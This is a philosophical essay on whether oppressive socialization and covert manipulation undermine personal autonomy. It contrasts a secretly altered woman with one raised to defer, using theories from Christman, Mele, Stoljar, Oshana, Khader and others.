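*Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (Wolf 1987) introduces JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant. JoJo belongs with these cases because his childhood seems to have left him unable to tell right from wrong. His upbringing wasn't oppressive socialization in the sense that applies to Vera, though, because it taught him to dominate other people.

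### Sour grapes and learned preferences

Vasanti seems to have lowered her expectations to fit what was available, and philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. Jon Elster's classic example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and stops wanting them. On Elster's account, wanting something out of reach is unpleasant, and an unconscious process, rather than a choice, relieves the discomfort by removing the desire. Elster distinguishes this from learning. A fox who tasted the grapes and found them sour would also stop wanting them, but because of something he had learned about the grapes.

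Other writers use the term more broadly. Nussbaum and Amartya Sen include preferences formed through lifelong habituation. Ann Cudd speaks of "deformed desires" when oppressed people come to want what oppresses them and turn away from goods they would otherwise want. Vera's preference fits these descriptions but not Elster's, because she never wanted an equal marriage and so had no such desire to lose. Ines did want one and, like the fox, lost the desire without noticing. But her case doesn't fit Elster's description either, because the change didn't come from her own mind and nothing had put an equal marriage out of her reach.

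The fox's self-deception doesn't show that Vera lacks autonomy, because she may simply have believed her parents. Many theorists treat adaptive preferences as clearly non-autonomous, though Serene Khader holds that a person can have them and still be autonomous. The majority view becomes harder to defend as the definition of adaptive preferences broadens to include those formed by habituation, because most people also acquire values that nobody questions in this way.

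### The feminist intuition

Although feminists disagree about individual cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports considerable agreement among them that oppressive socialization in general diminishes autonomy. Natalie Stoljar calls the underlying reaction the "feminist intuition" and states it as the claim that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous" (quoted in Lee 2022, *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*).

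Stoljar applies it to women Kristin Luker interviewed for *Taking Chances*. They had access to contraception and knew how to use it, but took risks, became pregnant and had abortions. Luker defended them as rational because they had weighed the advantages and disadvantages. Stoljar is more interested in the norms that affected how they weighed them. Some of the women thought that it was unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, that pregnancy made her more worthy, or that she had to prove her fertility before a man would marry her.

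According to Stoljar, these women pass the usual procedural tests, such as endorsing their desires and having coherent desires. If they still lack autonomy, the reason must be the content of the norms. They believe something false about what makes a woman worthy, and they can't see that it is false because they have internalized it.

Elizabeth Sperry objects that Stoljar hasn't established that the women interviewed internalized anything. A woman in the 1960s had strong economic reasons to marry. She might have known that men would value her only if she proved fertile, and acted on that knowledge without sharing the men's values. One interviewee stopped using contraception because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, which Sperry interprets as a protest. The same decision can come from a false belief about one's own worth or from an accurate belief about what men want, and Stoljar's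 argument works only when the false belief causes the decision.

Vera fits Stoljar's description by stipulation, but whether Ines does depends on what "influenced by" means. If it means that socialization produced the preference, the intuition is about history and doesn't cover her. If it is enough that the preference embodies an oppressive norm, both women lack autonomy, and the secret alteration adds nothing to the case against Ines's autonomy. Hill's diagnosis has the same consequence, because he thinks that the Deferential Wife fails to treat herself as a moral equal, however she came to be deferential.

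Susan Babbitt's version leaves some room for a difference between social conditioning and covert manipulation. She argues that even with full information and a vivid imagination, the Deferential Wife would still choose deference, because servility defines her sense of who she is. She would have to undergo a kind of conversion before she chose otherwise. That might be true of Vera. It is less likely to be true of Ines, who has only one new preference and whose sense of who she is formed over a lifetime without it.

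### Recognizing the right norms

Wolf argues that if responsibility required people to create themselves, no one would be responsible. She requires sanity instead, which includes the ability to recognize what is right. Most childhoods leave people with this ability, but JoJo's did not, and Wolf doubts that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. This would explain why one upbringing can do more damage than another, although no child controls either. However, Wolf relies partly on our ordinary reaction to JoJo, and the survey data in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* do not seem to support her account of that reaction. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) also rejects using Wolf's argument to excuse servility, arguing that bad circumstances can give a person good reasons to defend her own worth.

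Benson's early theory requires less than Wolf's. It requires what he calls normative competence, the ability to be aware of the standards that apply to one's conduct, appreciate them, and use them to decide what to do. These standards need not be objective moral truths, and they come from the people and institutions in a person's life, such as her friends, family and workplace. The student in his example is therefore a difficult case, since she knows the fashion industry's standards thoroughly and applies them to herself with skill. To call her incompetent, Benson needs another source of better standards. He suggests that members of oppressed groups develop them together, for instance in consciousness-raising groups.

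Benson later turned to self-worth. He describes a doctor who treats his wife's excitable, passionate temperament as a sign of mental instability. She trusts him and comes to believe it. Her reasoning is as good as ever, but she no longer thinks she is competent to answer for what she does. She doesn't resist the change, because a respected medical profession supports the reasons for it. Her case falls between Ines's and Vera's. Like Ines, she is an adult whose outlook other people change, but they do it openly, and her husband may be as sincere as Vera's teachers. Benson thinks the harm lies in how she now regards herself, so his diagnosis would be the same if her husband had been lying.

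Lee objects to Stoljar's version of normative competence, which requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. Diana Meyers describes a macho husband who overpowers his wife, sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and respects himself for it. Like Luker's women, he cannot see that his norms are false, so on Stoljar's account he is just as non-autonomous as they are. Lee finds this implausible because the husband's social position gives him advantages that the women lack.

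The same problem arises within Vera's family. Suppose she has a brother who learned from the same parents and church that wives should defer to their husbands. If autonomy depends on how they acquired this belief, or on whether they can see that it is false, he has lost as much autonomy as she has. Anyone who thinks that only Vera has lost autonomy must also consider how the belief has harmed her since her upbringing.

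Normative competence can distinguish Ines from Vera, but only by what each can recognize today. The day before the alteration, Ines could have explained what is wrong with a marriage in which one person always defers. If she can still follow that explanation and feel its force, she remains competent. Vera may never have heard it from anyone she trusted. In that case Ines, who was manipulated, is more autonomous than Vera, who had an ordinary childhood, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

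### Power over one's present life

Marina Oshana holds that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". Her best-known example is the imagined Taliban Woman, who may not support herself, has no legal custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative. She doesn't control this life, even if she endorses it. Conversely, a newly released prisoner who would rather go back to prison can be autonomous, provided he is rationally competent, because nobody else is now running his life.

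*The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) cites a comparison from Oshana's work. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological processes, but one lives in a society that gives her no way out. The woman who could leave is more autonomous.

With Ines and Vera, we can do the reverse by keeping their circumstances the same while their histories differ. Oshana's condition about power counts against both if they live in Vera's town with no income and nobody to turn to, and against neither if Vera has a salary and friends like Ines's. In the original story, Ines wakes up with as much power over her life as she had the night before. By this measure, she loses autonomy only later, as she gives up her job or lets her husband take over the money, and she would lose just as much if she did so for any other reason.

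Oshana's condition doesn't depend on upbringing either. If Vera had a sister who rejected everything their parents taught but still had to bargain with a husband and neighbours who expect obedience, the condition would count against the sister's autonomy as much as Vera's.

Khader objects to theories of this kind because they treat having to resist or negotiate as a sign of reduced autonomy. In the version Stoljar proposed in 2014, an autonomous person must be able to go against oppressive norms without loss. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and asserts herself only selectively, because colleagues and clients may otherwise see her as less competent or as aggressive. Refusing would harm her career, while complying may reinforce what people expect of other women. Even if Lydia understands all this perfectly and chooses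 accordingly, she lacks autonomy by Stoljar's condition, because she can't break the norms without loss.

Khader's main argument is practical. She thinks feminists' intuitions conflict too much to settle the matter, so we should ask what happens when people use a concept of autonomy. Since autonomy protects people from paternalism, defining oppressed people as less autonomous gives them a weaker claim than the powerful to run their own lives. It could also mean that forcing a new opportunity on them counts as making them more autonomous.

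Oshana replies that social conditions reduce people's autonomy, and that a theory describing this has no effect on them. Catriona Mackenzie distinguishes self-governance, which concerns a person's capacities, from self-determination, which includes her opportunities, so someone who lacks opportunities may still be able to govern herself. Khader answers that Mackenzie still has to explain why self-governance should take priority when the two conflict. None of this proves that Lydia or Vera is autonomous, because calling a woman non-autonomous can be dangerous even when it is correct. But it is a good reason for anyone who judges autonomy by circumstances to state separately whether the woman can think and decide for herself.

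### Minimal views and the fear of finding dupes

On Sarah Buss's account, almost every adult is autonomous. A person governs herself unless some affliction, such as intense pain, fear, depression or obsession, distorts her reasoning. Narayan's similar test requires only that the chooser be unimpaired and uncoerced. She adds that a choice can pass this test despite considerable social pressure, and even if it was the only morally acceptable option. The Deferential Wife, the student and most of the Pirzadi women seem to pass both tests. Vasanti's case is less certain, because she may be staying with her violent husband out of fear.

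Narayan sets a low standard for autonomy because she asks when the state may forcibly stop women from following a custom. She argues that compulsory unveiling exposes women to police power just as compulsory veiling does, and compares it to letting officers chase women who wear make-up and forcibly scrub it off.

She also thinks that Western feminists tend to mistakenly imagine a woman in another culture as either a "prisoner of patriarchy", who complies only because others force her, or a "dupe of patriarchy", who accepts all the norms of her culture without criticism. The Pirzadi women are neither. They choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, which they lack the power to take apart. The bundle includes money because, as Khader notes, the shrine's income depends on the women's visible purity.

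Vera is very nearly a dupe in Narayan's sense, because she is stipulated to approve without reservation. Even if we judged her case correctly, we would learn little about women from conservative homes who behave as she does but have mixed feelings.

Ines also seems to pass both minimal tests, unless an implanted preference counts as an impairment. This may be the right result for Narayan's purpose, because the police have no more right to interfere in Ines's marriage than in Vera's. But Ines also passed the tests the day before the alteration, so they can't explain how it affected her autonomy, if it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection about upbringing, that minimal views overlook the complex effects of gender norms on people's agency.

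Andrea Westlund also doesn't assume that women who accept subordination are dupes, but she requires more for autonomy than Narayan does. She imagines two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. Only one is prepared to respond to critics, even if they don't convince her, and Westlund counts only this woman as autonomous. Ines might pass this test, because she still has her firm opinions and her practice in arguing with her husband, and could use both to defend her new preference. If Vera defends hers equally well, she and Ines get the same result.

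### If the installed value had been a good one

If the content of Ines's preference is what makes it non-autonomous, the manipulator could have avoided the problem by installing a different preference. For example, the brainwashers in Mele's case make Beth, a philosopher, as devoted to her work as Ann is. Wilson holds that our choices lack autonomy to the degree that they come from a failure of self-respect, such as not treating our own plans as mattering as much as other people's. She uses this to explain why both a cult member brainwashed by a leader and a subservient wife lack autonomy. The explanation fits them because both are servile, but Beth is not. Wilson presents self-respect as only one necessary condition for autonomy, so she could add another, unrelated to self-respect, that Beth fails to meet.

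Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to show that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy. If self-government means government by a person's real self, her deference may be part of that self, because people's deepest values can have almost any content. If it means something else, such as having correct values, the theorist must explain why being wrong about values is a failure to govern oneself.

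Garnett's own solution is to examine deference itself. A deferential person treats someone else's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever those wishes are, and so lets that person rule her. She may have chosen this life autonomously, but she has less autonomy in living it. This is equally true of Ines and Vera once they defer. Whether each of them chose that life autonomously is a separate question, and Ines's night could matter to it, because she went to bed as someone who would not have chosen to defer.

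Garnett doubts that history can do the same for Vera's case. Deferential values can come from the same education and socialization as anyone's fundamental values, so how she acquired hers need not set them apart. However, *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* argues that conditions on a person's past, present and future can reveal the effects of oppressive socialization without limiting what she may value.

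Martin (2024), in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*, thinks that content-neutral theorists consider too narrow a range of damage. They worry about girls who get no schooling or are punished for being curious. But a culture also supplies the ideas through which people understand themselves, and can do so without coercing anyone. One of Martin's real-life examples is a university student who performed in abusive pornography and said that it made her feel strong and independent. She valued autonomy, but her culture had given her a poor idea of how to express it.

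This suggests that Vera may be worse off than Ines in one respect. Ines formed her ideas of strength and of a good marriage before anyone manipulated her, and she may still have most of them to think with, while Vera got hers from the people who taught her to defer. But every child gets such ideas from the people around her, including a girl whose parents taught her just as early and insistently that spouses are equals.

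## Whether the person would have resisted

In John Christman's historical theory, the person herself judges whether a value is her own. The test is whether she would have resisted the value's development. It sets no limit on what she may want, and it seems to mean that others don't have to judge her upbringing.

### The 1991 conditions

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, sets three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes before criticizing them. A person is autonomous relative to a desire if:

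1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not (or would not) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, adds that the person must have been in a position to reflect on the process. He says that someone attends to a process when she has a description of the reasoning or causes behind the desire available to think about, and resists it when she is moved to try to counteract it, even if the attempt would fail. His example is his own wish to sleep, which he has because he slept badly and his coffee has worn off. Understanding this doesn't make him less tired, but he would rather go on working, so the wish isn't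 autonomous.

The person's attitude to the process matters, not her attitude to its result. For example, someone might be dismayed to learn in advance whom she will fall in love with, but have no objection to the way it happens.

The rationality condition requires only that Vera's reasoning contain no obvious contradictions, not that her beliefs be true. Christman rejects a stricter, objective standard in *Autonomy and Personal History* because it would separate autonomy from the judgments real people make. So Vera doesn't fail this condition just because she is wrong about what wives owe their husbands.

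### Asking Ines and Vera

Ines slept through the alteration, so the first condition depends on what she would have done if she had known about it. Christman's wording doesn't settle which Ines we should consult. The Ines who went to bed that evening would have resisted the change. Her mind was clear and her reasons were consistent, so we can't dismiss her objection under the other two conditions. If we consult her, the preference isn't autonomous.

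We can't be as sure about Ines after she wakes up. She approves of deferring to her husband, but she may not approve of how she came to want it. She still has most of her old opinions, and she probably still disapproves of secretly operating on people in their sleep. If so, she is glad to have the preference but appalled by how she got it, and she still fails the test. If the manipulator also made her grateful for the method, she meets the first condition and can fail only the second.

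Vera has no earlier self to consult, because a newborn has no views about marriage. At four she may have refused to fetch her father's slippers, but four-year-olds refuse to brush their teeth too, and if such protests were enough to show that a value isn't autonomous, hardly any adult value would be. At twelve she could judge better, though partly with values her parents had already taught her. The adult Vera would probably thank her mother. We can also imagine a Vera who grew up in another family and would have objected strongly, but her values come from a life the real Vera never had.

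| Who judges | Ines | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| The person before the process | Resists | Has no values to judge by |
| The person partway through | Is asleep | May protest, but judges partly by what she has been taught |
| The person afterwards | Likes the preference, may reject the method | Approves of both |
| The person with a different history | Resists, since this is simply the unaltered Ines | May resist, but with values from another upbringing |

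Someone who thinks that only Ines lacks autonomy could consult the earlier Ines in one case and the adult Vera in the other, but those are two different tests. A uniform rule would be to consult the latest version of the person who had mature capacities and had not yet been changed by the process. Under this rule we would consult Ines at bedtime, but in Vera's case there is nobody to consult. This doesn't mean that Vera passes, because passing requires someone who could object but wouldn't.

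If each woman judges afterwards, Vera passes and Ines fails, but Ines fails only if the manipulator didn't also change her opinion of secret brain surgery. If he had made her approve of it, she would pass, and it would be strange if manipulating her further could make her autonomous.

Christman describes a woman much like Vera in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*. Her culture forcefully taught her that women should aspire only to serve their husbands, however unhappy or abused they are. She then moves to a place with many opportunities for women but turns them all down. Christman uses her to show why some philosophers think freedom requires more than an absence of obstacles. They call her unfree because her upbringing did not let her reflect on her emerging values in light of reasonable alternatives.

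This diagnosis relies on the requirement that she was in a position to reflect, not on what she would have resisted, so Vera's case would depend on how much room her parents gave her to reflect. Christman also says that his model applies to adults whose childhoods were not "manipulative and autonomy-inhibiting", and admits that this is a highly artificial assumption. Making that assumption about Vera would presuppose an answer to the question we are asking. Khader lists a later work by Christman among those that treat a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission as evidence that traditional lives can be autonomous.

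### Norms too deep to resist

In 1991 Paul Benson objected that a sufficiently thorough upbringing removes the resistance that Christman tests for. Natalie Stoljar restates the objection in her chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014). When oppressive norms are deeply ingrained, it isn't plausible that a woman would have repudiated the way she learned them if she had been aware of it. Women who adopt traditional roles may think it entirely proper that their mothers taught them to.

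Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* illustrates the problem using two young women whose older partners each suggest that they would be more attractive with larger breasts. After thinking it over, Julie leaves her partner, while Meredith books surgery. If Meredith would recoil on learning that patriarchal norms of beauty had shaped her desire, Christman can explain why it isn't autonomous. But if she has fully absorbed those norms, she may endorse the upbringing that instilled them.

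In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman makes similar criticisms of other theories. Some theories base autonomy on how well a person's desires fit together, and he objects that an entire life can be "'coherently' manipulated". Robert Young proposed that people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they still identify with it after becoming aware of how socialization produced it. Christman replies that severe enough conditioning could make someone identify with the desire even then. He needs his second condition, about factors that inhibit self-reflection, to protect his own theory from the same objection.

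Killmister thinks Benson's objection is misguided. Suppose a woman's upbringing indoctrinated her about beauty but not about everything. She can compare what she learned about beauty with her other values, and if she reconciles the two, the norms have plausibly become her own. Suppose instead that it indoctrinated her about everything. Then either these values now make up who she is, or she has a true self that society never shaped. Few of Christman's critics believe in such a self, so Killmister thinks they should accept that the values are hers.

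This is a good answer to anyone who claims that Vera would secretly object, but Benson's objection doesn't depend on that claim. If an upbringing produces both a value and the standards by which a woman later judges that upbringing, we learn very little about the upbringing from her approval. The same is true of a woman who approves of having learned to insist on equality. So Benson has shown that passing this test is poor evidence that Vera is autonomous, but not that she lacks autonomy.

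Killmister's argument also applies to Ines. If her new preference survives a year of honest comparison with everything else she cares about, it is as much her own as Meredith's reconciled norms are Meredith's. On this view, the night may have taken away Ines's autonomy about deference only for a while.

Rodríguez Apólito (2020), in *Limiting Heteronomy*, argues that theories like Christman's suit isolated cases of manipulation or coercion but not racism or sexism that affects a person's whole development. These theories judge an influence by the person's settled character and provide no way to question that character itself. The alteration went against a settled character that Ines already had, whereas Vera's upbringing produced hers.

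In his chapter for Veltman and Piper, Benson writes that he "once held" a view much like Stoljar's. He now thinks that some women have strong reasons to accept traditional norms and can take genuine ownership of what they do. This is compatible with his original objection, because someone can be autonomous even if a particular test can't establish it.

### Mele's criticisms and the change to alienation

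Two of Mele's criticisms concern the third condition. One is that, as worded, it requires the person to be rational only when reflecting on how the desire developed. A woman could have acquired a desire sensibly, hold on to it irrationally now, and still meet the condition. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover present rationality too.

Mele also denies that conflicting desires are enough to destroy autonomy. A shout makes a sprinter at the starting line briefly want not to run. Spectators have played this prank before, so she has a considered policy of ignoring shouts unless something is blocking her path, and she runs. Mele doesn't see how merely having the weaker desire makes her less autonomous in running. She might be less autonomous if she had judged it best to stay put but could not control her urge to run. By the same reasoning, Vera's deference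 could be autonomous even if she occasionally wished to have her own way.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) replied to Mele and conceded two further problems with the 1991 test. Irrelevant accidents can affect what a person would have done in an imagined situation, and a person's attitude to a trait may differ from their attitude to its origin. Christman might love being able to play the piano but hate his teacher's methods. By the 1991 test, his playing would seem not to be autonomous, which is hard to believe. He also admitted that his focus on desires was too narrow, since people can be autonomous or not about their values, character traits and habits too.

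The version in his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* is about a person's basic organizing values and commitments. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, quotes it in full. A person is autonomous relative to such a characteristic if:

1. She has the social, bodily, emotional and intellectual competence to form effective intentions based on it.
2. She can, in general, reflect critically on it and on her other basic motives.
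3. We imagine her reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, and in the light of an adequate account of the history that produced it.
4. In that case she would not be alienated from it, meaning that she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life.
5. Nothing distorts the reflection we are imagining.

This version seems to deal with both problems that Christman conceded. Requiring a variety of conditions makes the result less dependent on accidents, and the pianist can now dislike his lessons without being alienated from his playing.

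Christman gives a further reason for choosing alienation. Other theories require people to identify with their motives, which can mean either acknowledging a trait or endorsing it wholeheartedly. Acknowledgment is too weak a requirement, since someone can acknowledge an addiction without governing herself, and wholehearted endorsement is too strong, because most people live with some inner conflict. Alienation involves "feeling constrained by the trait and wanting decidedly to repudiate it", so a person can have mixed feelings without being alienated. The test also doesn't require her to imagine being without the trait, which Christman thinks may be psychologically impossible for many autonomous people. That makes the test easier for someone like Vera, who may be unable to picture herself as anything other than a deferential wife.

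The revision that rescues the pianist makes it harder to explain what is wrong in Ines's case. Under the 1991 account, her horror at the secret alteration would have been enough to make her preference non-autonomous. Under the 2009 account, she can deplore what someone did to her and still be comfortable with the result, as the pianist does with his teacher. Unless she finds that an installed preference has no place in her life story, only the fifth condition prevents the preference from counting as autonomous.

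Stoljar finds a related problem in her chapter for Veltman and Piper. Elster's fox is no longer frustrated once he stops wanting the grapes, so on Christman's account he seems to become autonomous by giving up. A girl who stops wanting a career that her family would never allow likewise loses the desire she would have felt alienated from. Christman had earlier denied that a slave becomes freer when her chains make her stop wanting freedom. To keep that judgment, he has to count the pressure of the chains as distorting her reflection.

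### Quante's doubts about alienation

Quante argues that "alienation" is as ambiguous as "identification". It can mean a mild rejection of a trait, or a rejection so deep that the person can no longer function as a unified agent. If only deep alienation removes autonomy, the non-alienation condition is too weak, because someone can steadily disapprove of a trait and still function as a unified agent. But if mild alienation also removes autonomy, the condition is nearly as demanding as wholehearted endorsement.

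Suppose Vera comes to dislike her deference a little at fifty. If mild alienation is enough to undermine autonomy, she loses autonomy over her deference just as she begins to think critically about it, and she had more when she was content. Quante thinks this is backwards, because judging one of her own traits unfavourably is itself an exercise of autonomy. Christman can answer that she lacks autonomy only if she rejects the trait and can't get rid of it, like a smoker who wants to quit and can't. Quante replies that the problem is then her inability to change, or some disabling effect of her judgment, rather than the judgment itself.

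Quante also asks whose standards apply when an observer imagines the reflection on the person's behalf. If the observer uses Vera's own standards, she may feel no alienation even where it would be appropriate, which is Benson's objection again. If the observer uses general assumptions about what people need and want, the result no longer reflects Vera's personality and history. The bottom two rows of the table show these options, and the 2009 version doesn't specify which to use.

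Quante proposes that we stop looking for a complete list of conditions. We should presume that adults are autonomous and withdraw the presumption only when someone gives a specific reason for doubt. In Ines's case there is an obvious reason, since someone altered her brain. In Vera's case, a critic would have to give a particular reason, perhaps that her parents punished her for asking questions. This is a sensible way to treat people, and it protects women like Vera from having to prove that they are autonomous. But we still need to know which facts about a childhood are good reasons for doubt, and we can't work that out from the presumption alone.

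### Reflection free of distortion

Christman's best reply to most of these objections is that a person's approval counts only if nothing has distorted the reflection behind it. We can then disregard Ines's gratitude for the alteration if the manipulator made her grateful, and Vera's approval of her upbringing if she approves only because it left her unable to question it.

The requirement seems to lead to a regress. Taylor explains in *Human Flourishing and Autonomy as Passive* how this regress arises for any theory on which a person must sanction an action for it to be autonomous. Sanctioning is also an action, so it seems the person must sanction that too, and so on.

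Christman has a good answer to the worry that the person's reflection would itself need the approval of some further reflection. He requires only that it be free of factors, such as drugs and emotional stress, that we know cloud people's thinking. The one exception is when she autonomously chose, with a clear head, to expose herself to the factor. If Ines had asked for the alteration in the hope of saving her marriage, the night would have been her own doing.

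It is less clear that Christman can avoid circularity. He needs to identify the distorting factors without first deciding who is autonomous, and for some factors he can. Fury and drugs impair a person's reasoning about her tax return as well as her marriage, so we can detect their effects by testing her on a neutral subject. But Ines reasons as well as ever about her taxes, and presumably Vera does too, so both would pass a general test of reasoning.

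Christman also counts manipulation as a distorting factor, but Killmister complains that he never explains what it is, so we can't tell whether Meredith's upbringing qualifies or even what we would need to know about it to decide. If "manipulation" just means influence that undermines autonomy, the definition is circular. If it means secret influence by another agent, the definition covers what happened to Ines without being circular, but someone still has to explain why secrecy and another agent's involvement matter. It also doesn't apply to Vera, whose teachers were open and sincere.

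Two of his other examples, a lack of minimal education and a lack of exposure to alternatives, do bear on Vera's case. Almost every woman she knew lived as she does. But a girl whose family and neighbours all believed in equal marriage may never have met a deferential wife either. If a lack of exposure to alternatives distorts reflection, it distorts this girl's reflection too. We could say that Vera missed something valuable and the other girl did not, but then we are using our own view of marriage to decide who is autonomous. Stoljar concludes in Veltman and Piper that Christman's theory can classify such preferences as non-autonomous only by relying on a moral theory about which education and alternatives are adequate.

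Some standards would be more neutral. We could require that every child learn that adults disagree about how to live, and be able to question what she is taught without fear. This is a moral standard for childhoods, but it doesn't favour equal marriage over deferential marriage. A religious upbringing in which the parents welcomed argument could meet it, while a sheltered egalitarian one could fail. This is the most promising way to rescue the fifth condition, although we would have to evaluate people's upbringings to assess their autonomy. Whether Vera meets the condition would then depend on how her parents responded to her questions.

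Christman concedes in Veltman and Piper that his account of reflection was "undertheorized" and may still face the regress. His new proposal relies less on reflection. When people act deliberately, they act as a certain kind of person, such as a mother or a teacher, and in doing so they usually reaffirm that being such a person is worthwhile. Alienation occurs when they fail to reaffirm this.

Christman illustrates the idea with two women whom criminals forced into prostitution. Irina hates her captors, never stops planning to escape, and acts as a survivor, so she keeps a minimal autonomy although she can't leave. Kaew stays on after paying off her debt and eventually helps run the bar and traffic other women. Christman thinks Kaew may be autonomous if she acts as a resilient survivor who supports her family, but not if she has come to think of herself as worthless.

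Because this reaffirmation happens in acting, it doesn't need a further act of approval, which helps with the regress. But both women reaffirm their preference in this way, since each feels like a good wife whenever she defers. They still differ in continuity. Christman remarks that a manic person's overflowing affection seems not to be her own because it doesn't fit the identity that normally guides her. On the first morning, Ines's deference doesn't fit her identity either, while Vera's always has. After ten years of deferring, though, Ines's identity may well have changed to match, and by this standard the preference would then be hers.

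### Endorsement by degrees

Marilyn Friedman avoids some of these difficulties by setting a low threshold for autonomy and treating anything above it as a matter of degree. Benson summarizes and criticizes her view in his chapter for Veltman and Piper. For Friedman, an autonomous choice reflects wants or values that are important to the person and that she has reaffirmed on reflection. For minimal autonomy, "practically any self-reflective reaffirmation will do", but the person also needs significant alternatives and enough competence to act on her values despite some obstacles. The more probing and extensive her reflection, the more autonomous she is.

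Friedman considers only the reflection the actual person has carried out, so nobody has to decide which version of Ines or Vera should do the judging. Ines crosses the threshold on the first morning, once she has thought her preference over and approved of it. Vera has had decades to think about hers, but may never have thought about it very hard, and she has fewer alternatives. So Ines could easily be the more autonomous. Friedman's view handles Vera's case better than a yes-or-no test does, but it gives no weight to what happened to Ines in the night.

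Friedman defends the low threshold partly on political grounds. She thinks autonomous choices deserve special respect, and that a demanding theory would deny it to too many people, especially those whom society already overlooks. Benson answers that such respect usually depends on a person's capacity for autonomy rather than on whether she exercises it in a given choice. If he is right, we could conclude that Vera's preference isn't autonomous without giving anyone permission to run her life. He also warns that a theory can count too many people as autonomous. Someone may still reaffirm her values on reflection even after manipulation has destroyed her sense that she is fit to answer for her own decisions, and a theory that counts her as autonomous hides the wrong others have done to her.

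Friedman also holds that a person who values autonomy and chooses accordingly is more autonomous than one who doesn't. Vera would then be less autonomous than a woman who insists on making her own decisions, no matter how carefully each had reflected. Benson objects that caring about autonomy gives it a larger place among a person's values but doesn't make her choices more autonomous than equally considered choices based on other values. Friedman's theory sets no conditions on content, so she should presumably agree. Which of the two women is more autonomous would then depend on how well each has thought about her marriage.

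A measure of this could take some account of history by giving a reaffirmation more weight when the person tests the value against beliefs and experiences that the process in question did not give her. Ines's approval on the first morning would count for little, because she has not yet tested the value against anything. It would count for more after she had argued the matter through with her old friends and colleagues. Vera has fewer independent beliefs and experiences to draw on, but she could gain some, perhaps from a friendship with a woman who lives differently or from years of seeing how her own marriage works.

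## Whether the person's own capacities were bypassed

Christman's test relies on a person's opinion of the process that gave her a value, and the same process may have shaped that opinion. Mele asks instead whether the process bypassed her capacities to examine a value and then keep it, change it or give it up. De Marco (2022) calls such theories "bypassing views" in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*.

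Ines was asleep, so the alteration bypassed her capacities. If her husband had instead spent a year persuading her that he should have the last word, she might have ended up with the same preference, but her own judgment would have helped to produce it. Even if the manipulator also made her grateful for the operation, her capacities would still have been bypassed. Capacities can also be bypassed without a manipulator. Mele expects that the great majority of readers who excuse a brainwashed killer would also excuse one whose values had been changed by a brain tumour.

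### Values a person cannot shed

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele made bypassing one part of a condition on autonomy. A person has a value autonomously only if she is not compelled to have it, in a special sense of "compelled" that Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out. She is compelled to have it if:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, however modest they were.
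2. The bypassing left her practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange or carry out the bypassing herself.
4. She has no attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, and had none earlier, apart from any that are themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't ask for.

Someone is practically unable to shed a value if she can't bring about the circumstances that would enable her to lose it and they won't arise anyway. Mele imagines a father so devoted to his children that he cannot stop caring about them. He might have reason to try if CIA agents convinced him that they would otherwise destroy his children's lives, but he can't arrange that, and it isn't going to happen. Few people would deny that this father's love is his own. Nor would many deny that Martin Luther's commitment to his protest was his own, though he reportedly declared that he could do nothing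 other than stand by it. So being practically unable to shed a value isn't enough to make it non-autonomous.

Bypassing someone's capacities isn't enough to remove responsibility either, as Mele's case of Carl shows. Carl has committed to eating no snacks for six months. A few times a day he feels a moderately strong urge to have one, which he can always resist, though occasionally he doesn't. A manipulator then starts flashing subliminal snack messages at him, which give him about one such urge a day. Carl gives in to 5 per cent of these, or roughly nine snacks over six months. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from the messages. De Marco adds that many everyday influences probably bypass our capacities too, so a theory on which bypassing always removed responsibility would excuse much of what we do.

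Carl keeps his commitment throughout, and he can treat each urge as something to resist or give in to. Ines can't so easily treat her new preference this way, because it is now one of the things she consults when deciding what to do. The 1995 conditions don't settle whether she is compelled in Mele's sense. She meets the first and third, but we don't know whether she could give up the preference if her friends argued with her about it for long enough. The fourth is also uncertain. She presumably loved her husband and wanted a peaceful marriage before the operation, and if those attitudes support deferring to him, she isn't compelled. To be sure that she is compelled, we have to add that the manipulator made the preference permanent and that nothing in her earlier outlook favoured it.

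### The 2019 version

In *Manipulated Agents* (2019), Mele dropped the notion of unsheddable values. According to Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, the notion had caused confusion in Mele's long debate with McKenna, and Mele accepted part of the blame. Mele's 1995 conditions are about whether a person has a value autonomously, whereas his 2019 conditions are about whether she acts freely and is directly responsible for an action. Her responsibility is direct if it doesn't come entirely from something else she did, as a drunk driver's might.

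Sally, the kind woman turned killer, meets these four conditions. They cover people whose values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing until manipulators suddenly and radically changed those values. As Mele words the fourth condition, if a victim can still refrain, she must owe this ability entirely to implanted values radically unlike the ones she lost. If she can't refrain, her inability need only be like Luther's, which Daniel Dennett describes as coming from seeing one's situation clearly with one's rational control intact.

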